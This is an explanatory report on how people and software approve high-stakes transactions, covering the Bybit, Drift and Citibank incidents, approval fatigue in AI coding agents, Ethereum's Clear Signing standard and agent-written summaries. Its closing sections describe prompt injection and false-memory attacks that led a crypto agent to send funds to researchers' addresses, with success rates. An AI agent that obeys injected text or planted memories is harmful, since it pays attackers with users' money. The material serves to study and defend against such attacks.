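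Approvers see an accurate screen for some bad transactions and a false one for others. The table assumes that they catch 80% of bad transactions when the screen is accurate and none when it is false. The separate check in the last row does not use the screen and catches 80% in either case. These numbers are illustrative.

| Who must approve | Bad transactions missed if every screen is accurate | Missed if one in ten comes with a false screen |
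|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 28% |
| Three approvers | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Six approvers | 0.006% | 10.0% |
| Three approvers and a separate check | 0.16% | 2.1% |

Increasing the number of approvers from three to six barely changes the result in the right-hand column, because false screens cause nearly all the remaining misses. Adding one separate check removes about four-fifths of those misses.

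Even 0.8% is too low for a wallet like Bybit's, because that figure is correct only if one refusal stops the transaction. In a wallet that needs any three of six signatures, an attacker who fails with one keyholder can try another. If each of the six independently misses a bad transaction 20% of the time, and those who notice do not warn the rest, at least three will miss it in 9.9% of cases. A rule that any refusal freezes the transaction until someone has explained the refusal would therefore help more than requiring a fourth signature.

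Adding approvers can also make each one less careful. According to index.vn, Michael Pearl of the security firm Cyvers believes that the number of signers is not the real issue and that shared responsibility can reduce scrutiny. Approvers would then be more likely to miss the same problem, even when every screen is accurate.

Giving each signer a separate computer does not ensure independence either. In October 2024 attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, after infecting several developers' devices. The infected machines displayed legitimate transactions but sent different ones to the hardware wallets. According to CertiK, neither manual review nor simulation revealed this. A contributor to the forum discussion *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes that every signer use a different brand of hardware wallet, with each device decoding transactions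 itself. This would protect against a fault in one manufacturer's device, but if all the brands displayed only hashes, the signers would still depend on the website to learn what a transaction does.

### A second machine, a policy check or a simpler contract

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers calculate the transaction's hash on a separate, secured computer and compare it, character by character, with the hash shown on the hardware wallet. The security firm acknowledges that it inferred Bybit's practices from outside and may have some of them wrong, but the remedy fits the known facts well. If the second computer had fetched the original transfer from Safe's servers, its hash would not have matched the one on the hardware wallet. If the servers had held the attackers' version, the computer could have shown the delegate call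 and the unknown recipient.

The second computer has to get its information independently of the website. Marc warns that many people copy the transaction data from the website into a decoding or simulation tool. If the website is false, the tool correctly analyses whatever data the attacker supplied. The safest starting point is the signer's own knowledge of what the transaction should be, such as the warm wallet's address from Bybit's internal records.

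In its later article, Trail of Bits estimates that comparing hashes takes several minutes per transaction and considers this unrealistic for ordinary users. A few minutes is reasonable for a company moving part of a billion-dollar reserve, but someone whose agent makes twenty purchases a day will probably start to skip the comparison. Approvers can also miss errors when the screen is accurate.

Rivas and colleagues suggest an independent internal service that compares each transaction with rules the company has set in advance. Unlike human approvers, the service would not be subject to fatigue. A suitable rule for this wallet would have been short, allowing it to send ether only to the warm wallet and only by ordinary call. The false transaction broke both conditions.

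The check must happen before the devices sign, or the wallet's smart contract must enforce it. The attackers sent the signed transaction to the network themselves, so a service that checked transactions only when Bybit submitted them would have missed this one. The service must also check what the device is about to sign instead of what the website displays. Bybit already had an automated system, which it called an AI Risk Engine, to inspect suspicious withdrawals. According to Communications of the ACM, that system probably did not cover Safe's developer machine or the change to Safe's website.

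The third remedy is to remove the delegate call, the operation the attackers exploited. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit used a far more versatile contract than it needed. A contract that could only transfer ether and tokens would have had no delegate call, and its messages would have been simple enough for a hardware wallet to display in full. Trail of Bits recommends disabling delegate calls or restricting each signature to one approved program.

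With a simpler contract alone, the attackers could still have swapped Bybit's transfer for one to their own address. But they would have taken only the amount in that transaction, not the whole wallet, and a signer who checked the device could have seen that the recipient was wrong. An allowlist in the contract would have blocked even that transfer. A simpler contract is less flexible, however, and Bybit would have needed another way to do what it had itself done with a delegate call in January. A newly written contract may also contain errors that years of use have removed from Safe's.

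Of the three, a restricted contract with an allowlist offers the strongest protection in this case, because it would have worked even if every signer had been deceived and nobody had compared a hash. Changes to the allowlist would need equally strong protection.

Trail of Bits also proposes a time lock, which delays a transaction before it executes. During a delay, someone probably could have recognised the Bybit transaction as bad. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point report in *The Bybit Incident* that the company's monitoring software flagged the transaction as a critical attack in real time. Check Point sells such software, but the claim is plausible because a cold wallet rarely replaces its own program. There was no delay, so the warning came after the network had accepted the transaction.

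### Two signatures at Drift

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, removed a delay of this kind days before a theft on 1 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a loss of about $280 million, and BlockSec (2026) puts it at $285.3 million. Any two of the five keyholders on Drift's Security Council could approve a change to the platform's settings.

Two of the five members had signed the attackers' transactions in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires soon after signing, but a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone submits it. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* gives Drift's timeline, which begins on 23 March, when the first accounts for such transactions appeared. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, but by 30 March the attackers again had approvals from two members. On 1 April they used these to take over the platform's administrative powers within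 minutes. They then introduced a worthless token as collateral and removed the withdrawal limits.

The Drift hack probably also depended on misleading the signers. Drift said the attackers had obtained the approvals "likely through targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation", according to The Market Periodical's *Solana-based Drift Protocol Blames $270 Million Hack on ‘Durable Nonce’*. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also concludes that the two members did not know they were signing away administrative control. According to the security firm Cyfrin, all the keyholders had hardware wallets but could not verify what they were signing.

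Bybit's signers saw a false screen, but it is less certain that Drift's did. The attackers had posed as a trading firm for about six months, met Drift's staff in person and given them malicious developer tools. They might have used those tools to alter what the signers saw, or lied about the transactions to signers who trusted them and could not read the contents. A secure display that explained the transaction would have helped in either case.

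The attackers' task was easier because they needed only two of the five signatures. If each keyholder independently missed a bad request 20% of the time, two specific keyholders would both miss it 4% of the time. Attackers who could approach all five would get at least two signatures about 26% of the time, provided that nobody who refused warned the others.

The lack of a delay removed the last chance to stop the takeover. The security company Range reports that Drift's administrative changes previously had to wait, typically for 24 to 72 hours, but took effect immediately under the new arrangement. The signatures were over a day old when the attackers used them, but people watching the blockchain can't see a signed transaction until someone submits it. A delay starting at submission would have made the takeover public before it took effect, and the other three keyholders could have asked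 why two of their colleagues had approved it.

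## Two Citibank errors: what approvers and warnings missed

Employees at two Citigroup companies mistakenly approved very large transactions, though no attacker had deceived them or altered their screens. In August 2020 Citibank sent lenders about $894 million that it had intended to keep inside the bank. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell $58 million of shares, but entered an order for $444 billion and sold $1.4 billion before cancelling it. Neither error involved an AI agent, but the employees were doing the same job as a person who approves an agent's payments. Experiments published in 2026 show that people reviewing agents also miss many bad requests.

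### Three people approve the Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), five lenders were exchanging their parts of the loan for parts of a newer one in August 2020, and Revlon owed them interest up to the day of the exchange. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the other lenders as well. The principal was not due until September 2023.

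Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, had no straightforward way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Flexcube would then pay interest to every lender, while the employee redirected the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. If the employee did not redirect the principal properly, the software sent it to the lenders.

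Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that redirecting the principal involved three fields on the form, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". Citibank's manual told employees to enter the wash account in all three. The employee who prepared the payment entered it only in "principal", the natural choice for someone who wants to redirect principal.

The bank required three people to review such a payment. A "maker" entered it, a "checker" verified it, and an "approver", in this case a senior manager in Delaware, gave final consent. According to Furman, all three believed that filling in the "principal" field was enough. The checker and the approver therefore found the form filled in as they expected.

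Flexcube also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it did not show the amount. Citibank intended to send the interest out of the bank, so the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment, and it gave the employees no reason to stop.

As at Bybit, the three approvals were not independent, but here the approvers shared a mistaken belief rather than a false screen. The total would have been much harder to misread, because Citibank was about to send out roughly $900 million, more than a hundred times the interest of about $7.8 million. Software could have compared the two amounts without a person, since Revlon had sent Citibank the money for the interest that afternoon.

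### Two years to settle who could keep the money

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return their share, which totaled more than $500 million. They had a strong incentive to refuse because investors considered Revlon deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

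In February 2021 Furman ruled for the lenders under New York's discharge-for-value doctrine, which sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and because they were not yet entitled to repayment, whereas the debt in the leading New York case was already due. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

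A system that grades payments by whether they can be reversed should not treat every bank transfer as recoverable. Citibank knew who had its money and could sue them, yet it lost in the trial court and waited more than two years for a settlement.

### How a $58 million order became $444 billion

On a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets was selling a basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, explains the error in its *Final Notice* (2024). The order form accepted either the basket's value in dollars or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so this created orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

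The trader then checked the value, but looked at a field that was wrong. That field normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. A data feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, which would not look odd on a sale, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

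Several automatic controls then reduced the damage, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before execution | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
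| Orders remained open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges completed sales, mostly parts of larger orders | 283 | $1.4 billion |

A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override. Citigroup had set one at $2 billion and another at 200 million shares, but both applied to each stock separately, so 291 orders averaging about $670 million passed even though they totaled $196 billion.

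The execution system was also designed to sell gradually over the day. At 09:07, when it had sold less than 1% of what it received, the trader checked a separate risk system and saw a large and growing position that should not have been there. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after sending it. Citigroup lost $48 million. Gradual selling was meant to get better prices, but it also gave the trader time to cancel before the system sold more.

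Staff responsible for monitoring did not catch the error. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts it received about unusually large orders. The covering team was busy answering clients' questions about the fall in the market and searching the news for a cause. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team first emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled.

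### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

Before the order went out, the trader received a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click, without scrolling through the list.

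One soft block had a $100 million limit on the basket's total value. Its warning was the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because market data was missing, showed only a message that the total could not be found. The missing data had therefore produced a reassuring number in the field the trader checked and kept the alarming number out of the warning. Treating a failed calculation as a reason to stop, as with a token that has no known price, would have avoided both problems.

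The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override many warnings without reading them all. Forcing traders to scroll through the list would probably have helped little, since 711 warnings at 18 per screen fill 40 screens. Nearly all the warnings came from one typing error. A single line showing the total would have been more informative than the whole list.

The trader then got a shorter message, a "Final Trade Confirmation" that gave the number of orders and their total value, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader clicked "OK". This mistake is harder to blame on the design, although the box did not show the intended $58 million beside the total, and it appeared just after the trader had dismissed hundreds of other messages.

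Traders at the firm had reason to regard pop-ups as routine. The PRA describes an incident on the same desk in November 2020, when a trader closed a price-limit pop-up that turned out to matter. The trader said such pop-ups appeared often because of data and price-limit issues. Internal auditors also reported that year that nobody was monitoring whether overrides were appropriate. A record of overrides could have shown managers which warnings traders dismissed every time, so that the firm could remove them or replace them with hard blocks. Habit may have contributed to the 2022 mistake, though none of this proves it did.

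Both regulators concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London firm added a $4 billion block eleven days after the error and lowered its limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. A trader who accidentally entered a basket of $580 million instead of $58 million would still be well below the new $4 billion limit and would again depend on noticing a soft block.

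### How people respond to an agent's requests

The most extensive data on approving AI agents' actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose requests concern commands and files, not payments. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

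Users also choose to receive fewer approval requests as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share passes 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. That can work for programming, where people can often undo a bad change, but it is less suited to irreversible payments.

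Growing trust is only one possible reason for the change. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting it to suit them. Anthropic acknowledges this in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

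Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a language model reviews each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the groups, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, 17% is a poor result for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

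### Why frequent requests make approvals less informative

An approval is useful as evidence only if the person would have refused a bad request. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer approves all the safe ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous requests, about 0.2% of the approved ones are dangerous. If the reviewer catches 17%, the figure is 0.83%, and at 5% it is 0.95%, almost the same as the 1% without review. The approval records look nearly identical in all three cases because the reviewer approves at least 99% of requests.

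This loss of attention is often called approval fatigue. It is partly a reasonable response to experience, since someone who has read 50 requests and found nothing wrong learns that reading the next one will probably be a waste of time. Reviewing requests also takes time away from whatever the person is trying to get done. Careful review took about half a minute per request in one of the experiments below, and at that rate 100 requests take 50 minutes.

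Many people eventually turn approval requests off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that in practice let almost any command run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the study covered only reported problems, it cannot show how often either habit leads to harm.

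Frequent approvals can also be a poor guide to what a user wants. A wallet that raises a user's spending cap after 50 approvals in a row counts each approval as a sign that the user wanted the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. The cap could then rise fastest for the users who check payments least carefully.

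### Would fewer and better requests keep attention high?

People often reply that fatigue comes from bad design, and that users would pay attention if software asked them less often and explained more. Claude Code offers some support for this, since its users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often and cover larger decisions. But users reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the approach, so the difference does not show that they are better at spotting danger.

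Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the design of approval requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed twelve simulated actions by an agent, half of them unsafe. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and involved no real money. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

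Each volunteer used one of four designs.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

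Volunteers clearly gave fewer unsafe approvals when they saw more information. It is less certain that organising the facts around the consequence improved on the log. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Neither design did better than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers took at least twice as long with either design as with the short description, and rated both as much more demanding.

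Even with the best design, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests. The conditions favoured them, because each made only twelve decisions and half the requests were unsafe, so careful checking often found a problem. Someone reviewing a payment agent's requests might see one bad request in months.

The evidence for asking less often is weaker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action themselves, a model reviewed the actions for another, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. One of these was spending money, though again only in simulation.

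The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, yet this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to review every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved most of the overreach they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

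The requests that remained were more likely to be bad, because the actions that ran without any rule were all ones the task required, so one might have expected people to catch more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs and cannot isolate the reason. The study does rule out a simple version of the reply, that cutting the number of requests is enough to make people more careful. Anthropic's experiment supports this, since testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

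Continuous supervision has drawbacks too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's agent Operator on pages designed to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the research, supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

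Better-designed approval requests have more support than less frequent ones. A good request would show the user's instruction beside the exact transaction and its total effect. Citigroup's final confirmation showed the correct total but nothing to compare it with. An agent's user has usually stated a budget or a purpose, so the wallet can display "You asked to spend up to $150" above a payment of $1,500.

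But once software has both numbers, it can refuse the payment itself. Hossain and colleagues tested such an automatic gate separately from their volunteers, and it cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The gate also blocked any action when it lacked enough information to decide. That rule would have stopped the Citigroup trader's order as soon as the software failed to find the basket's value.

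## Ethereum's Clear Signing standard and summaries written by agents

Automatic checks and human approvers both need information about what a transaction will do. Ethereum wallets often lack it because they receive each transaction as unexplained code. On 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network's development, joined wallet makers and security firms in launching Clear Signing, an effort to have wallets describe transactions in plain language. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) lists the Bybit theft among the losses that blind signing, or approving a transaction without being able to read what it does, contributed to.

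The effort builds on ERC-7730, a proposed standard initiated by the hardware wallet maker Ledger. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a file, called a descriptor, that tells a wallet how to translate calls to a particular smart contract. The file gives the contract's address on each network, the name of the project behind it, and a label and format for each input. The descriptor is separate from the contract, so developers can add one to an existing contract without changing the contract.

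### One swap, from code to a sentence

*Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on ethereum.org, uses a trade on the exchange Uniswap as its example. The user swaps 1,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, for WETH, a token version of ether. The wallet receives Uniswap's contract address and a long string of hexadecimal digits. The first eight digits, 38ed1739, identify the contract function to run, and the rest are its inputs, without names or units.

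The wallet first looks for a descriptor that lists this contract's address on this network. It then finds the function in the descriptor whose code matches the first eight digits. It splits the remaining digits into inputs and formats each one as the descriptor specifies.

| Input | Value in the transaction | Format in the descriptor | What the wallet displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in | 1000000000 | Amount of the first token in the trade | Send: 1,000 USDC |
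| Minimum amount out | 420000000000000000 | Amount of the last token in the trade | Receive minimum: 0.42 WETH |
| Recipient | A 40-digit address | A name from a trusted source, or else the address | Recipient: the address |
| Deadline | 1767225600 | Date | Expires: 1 January 2026 |

The wallet must also scale the token amounts. USDC has 6 decimal places and WETH has 18, so the wallet divides the first number by 10^6 and the second by 10^18. The descriptor can also contain a sentence template, which the wallet fills with the formatted values to produce a summary such as "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH".

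This sentence leaves out the recipient. If a misled agent had entered a stranger's address, the user would pay 1,000 USDC, the stranger would get the WETH, and the sentence would be the same. Castillo and colleagues let wallets display either the sentence or the separate inputs. They recommend, but do not require, that wallets displaying the sentence also show the inputs or make them easy to open. When an agent proposes a transaction, the wallet should at least add the recipient if it is not the user's own account.

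Descriptors are especially useful for token allowances. The standard's example for an allowance replaces any very large number with the word "Unlimited". With such a descriptor, a SwapNet customer would have seen "Unlimited" beside the name or address of SwapNet's contract.

### Who writes the descriptions and who checks them

Anyone can write a descriptor, but Castillo and colleagues expect most to come from application developers, who know best how their contracts work. Those developers also have a reason to make their contracts sound harmless, so someone else has to check the text.

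New descriptors go to a public registry that the Ethereum Foundation hosts. Software checks that each descriptor follows the format and matches the contract's published code. Authors must also supply a test transaction for every function they describe and the text a wallet should display for it. The registry's maintainers then look for malformed or malicious entries. Ledger lists misleading or incomplete labels among the most common reasons for rejection. According to the tutorial, though, accepting a descriptor does not mean the maintainers have audited or endorsed it.

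Closer review is voluntary and comes afterwards, when an auditor can compare the description with the contract and publish an attestation, a signed statement that the description is accurate. A second proposed standard, ERC-8176, defines these attestations, according to Sourcify, a project that verifies the published code of smart contracts.

Each wallet decides which registries and reviewers to trust. One might require attestations from two security firms, while another displays anything in the Foundation's registry. Two people could therefore see different previews of the same transaction because their wallets follow different policies, which most users will never look up.

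A contributor to the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, objects that central registries are "honeypots for attackers", since anyone who alters one could mislead the users of many wallets at once. Attestations partly address this objection because a reviewer's signature on the original file should not be valid for an altered one, but they only help if the wallet requires a signature.

*ERC-8283*, another proposal, raises the opposite concern, that the registry could become a list of permitted contracts, with its maintainers as gatekeepers, if wallets begin to block transactions without descriptions. The proposal would replace it with a registry on the blockchain that anyone can write to, and wallets would rely on attestations alone. This would remove a bottleneck but also end the maintainers' screening.

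### Adoption by late 2026

At the launch in May, Ledger's wallet already supported Clear Signing, and more than 40 protocols had published descriptors, according to Bankless. They included Uniswap, the lending service Aave, the staking service Lido, and Safe, whose website the Bybit attackers altered. A few popular applications can account for many transactions, so descriptors from about 40 protocols may cover a lot of activity. But Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes the eventual task as covering millions of contracts across dozens of wallets.

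The format was still changing. In June, Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* described tools and a registry built for version 1. By late November, Castillo and colleagues had deprecated version 1 and released version 2.1.0, but the standard remained a draft. *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide for developers, warns that some hardware wallets may not support the more advanced features of version 2, so a user's device may be unable to display a published descriptor.

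### When a clear description does not help

If a contract has no descriptor, Castillo and colleagues recommend that the wallet display the raw inputs with a warning such as "Unknown function", so that users at least know they are signing blind. A policy engine could refer every transaction with such a contract to a person, or refuse it. This rule would hurt new and obscure applications most, including honest ones.

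Under the standard, a wallet must not use one contract's description for another. The Bybit attackers had named their function "transfer", but a wallet that follows the standard checks the contract's address as well as the function, so it would not have described their contract as an ordinary token.

Descriptions can also be wrong. Castillo and colleagues describe a worthless token whose self-reported name is USDT, so the wallet appears to show a transfer of the real stablecoin. Another token's name contains the word "to" followed by a well-known person's address name, so the finished sentence seems to describe a payment to that person. They recommend that wallets keep their own lists of genuine tokens and show full addresses beside names.

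Honest mistakes can have similar effects. An example in the standard gives the stablecoin DAI six decimal places, although the token has 18. A wallet that used six would display a payment of one DAI as a trillion DAI. Few people would approve that, but using 18 places for a token that has six would make a huge payment look negligible.

A description can become wrong after a reviewer approves it. Many contracts are upgradeable, so their owner can replace the program while users keep sending transactions to the same address. Castillo and colleagues tell developers to update the descriptor when an upgrade changes the contract's functions. If the new program keeps the same functions but behaves differently, the old description will still match, and nothing in the format will reveal the change.

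A false screen like the one at Bybit can mislead the user even when the description is perfect, so the user needs a separate device that does the translation itself. Castillo and colleagues require wallets to tie the description cryptographically to the transaction, so that nobody can substitute a different description on the way to the device. This doesn't protect a person who reads the description on an infected computer.

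A description can be accurate even if the contract is a fraud. "Deposit 1,000 USDC" correctly describes a payment into an investment scheme whose owner plans to keep the money. The fraudster can write the descriptor, and an honest auditor could attest that it matches the code. The research firm Four Pillars also concludes that the standard does not guarantee safety. To warn the user, a wallet would need separate information about the contract's reputation.

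Finally, the user may read an accurate description without understanding what it implies. A minimum of 0.42 WETH for 1,000 USDC means paying up to about $2,380 per ether. If ether is trading at $2,000, the user should get about 0.5 WETH, so the minimum allows them to receive 16% less than they should. The description doesn't include the market price, so it looks equally reasonable whether ether is trading at $2,000 or $2,380. Users who don't read English may not understand the description at all, because the standard expects every label to be in English and doesn't provide for translations.

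### What simulation adds

A descriptor translates the request, while a simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state to predict its outcome. In an example from the Ethereum Foundation (2025), the user sees a message that they will send 1 ETH and receive one NFT. If a contract promised an NFT but also took the user's USDC, a simulation could reveal the USDC transfer even if nobody had written a descriptor for the contract.

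A simulation that lists only balance changes will not show permissions such as allowances. The wallet must also check for new permissions, and even then it cannot predict when someone will use them.

The forecast also holds only for the state that the wallet copied. Suppose a simulation of the swap predicts 0.43 WETH. Before the network executes the transaction, other people's trades move the price:

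- If the swap would now yield 0.425 WETH, it goes through, because the result is still above the minimum of 0.42. The user gets less than the simulation predicted.
- If it would yield only 0.41 WETH, Uniswap's contract cancels the swap. The user keeps the 1,000 USDC and loses the network fee.

The contract enforces the 0.42, so a preview that shows only the 0.43, an unenforced forecast, would leave out the number that limits the user's loss.

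Other changes can be worse than a change in price. The owner of an upgradeable contract could replace its code after the simulation, or a malicious contract could behave differently once conditions on the blockchain change. Simulating again just before signing reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the blockchain's state can also change between signing and execution. An hour's delay for human approval makes the first simulation less reliable, so the wallet should at least repeat it when the person returns to approve.

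*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing a transaction's result by letting the wallet attach conditions, called assertions. After running the transaction, the network would check its effects against these conditions and undo the effects if any condition failed. The user would still pay the fee, because otherwise attackers could make the network do work without paying for it. For example, a wallet could require that the user receive the NFT and that nothing else in the account change.

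Some contracts already let users restrict what a transaction does once they have signed it, as with the minimum in the Uniswap trade. Forshtat and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that users currently have no way to do this. But such limits exist only where a contract's developer has provided them, while assertions would work with any contract. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation said it was exploring the idea as a next step alongside Clear Signing. The proposal is still a draft and requires a change to Ethereum itself. Someone would also have to choose the conditions, and an agent that had misunderstood the user could choose the wrong ones.

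### When the agent writes the summary

A wallet or an agent could show a user the message "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". The wallet copies each number from the transaction it is about to sign. The agent's language model writes the message from everything it has read, including the user's request, web pages and its own earlier notes, with no guarantee that it matches the transaction.

Many users would have no source of information other than the agent's summary. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes agents that hide all the technical work from a user who may know nothing about blockchains. This is a large part of the agents' appeal, but such a user cannot notice that a summary is wrong.

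The simplest cause is an error by the agent. *Intent2Tx* (2026) tested how well language models turn ordinary requests into Ethereum transactions, measuring whether each transaction ran and whether it changed the blockchain as a correct one would. Without looking up extra information, even strong models typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6 out of 1 on these measures. Looking up information helped every model, but many transactions still ran successfully and did the wrong thing. If an agent writes its summary from the request, the summary will describe what the user wanted instead of what the transaction does. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip was this kind of error, since the agent believed it was giving away about $300.

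A deceived agent may tell the user that a payment is going to the shop when it is going to a thief. A descriptor would show the address, but the user would still need to know the shop's real address to notice the difference.

Omissions are harder to detect because everything in the summary may be true. An agent might report a swap of 1,000 USDC without mentioning that it also granted the exchange an unlimited allowance. It may have judged the allowance routine, as many people do. A wallet can avoid this problem with fixed display rules, such as always showing the recipient and any new permission.

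### Planting false memories

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied agents misled by their own corrupted records. They first gave an X account and an Ethereum wallet to an agent built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and use social media. When a reply on X asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ETH, it did so, first on a test network and then with real money. The researchers then stopped this attack by marking other people's posts as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them.

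The same defence did not protect the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored its conversations with all users, across all applications, in one database. Patlan and colleagues planted a false record there through a Discord message. When a different person later asked the agent on X for a transfer, the agent sent the test currency to the researchers' address. The request was legitimate, and no hostile text appeared in that conversation.

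To measure the problem more widely, Patlan and colleagues built 135 simulated multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them. The tasks covered trading, basic transactions such as transfers, and a combined category of NFTs and votes in blockchain organisations. The researchers tested four models with three sets of instructions. The first was a default, the second warned the model about suspicious content in its memory and tools, and the third told it to show the details of any transaction and wait for the user's explicit confirmation. All three sets marked retrieved material as data.

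Pooling their counts across the three groups of tasks gives these results for false memories.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, default | With a security warning | When told to seek confirmation | Tasks completed without an attack, default | Same, when told to seek confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 92% | 62% | 122 of 135 | 18 of 135 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 77% | 48% | 122 of 135 | 25 of 135 |
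| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78% | 64% | 46% | 102 of 135 | 47 of 135 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75% | 51% | 40% | 126 of 135 | 101 of 135 |

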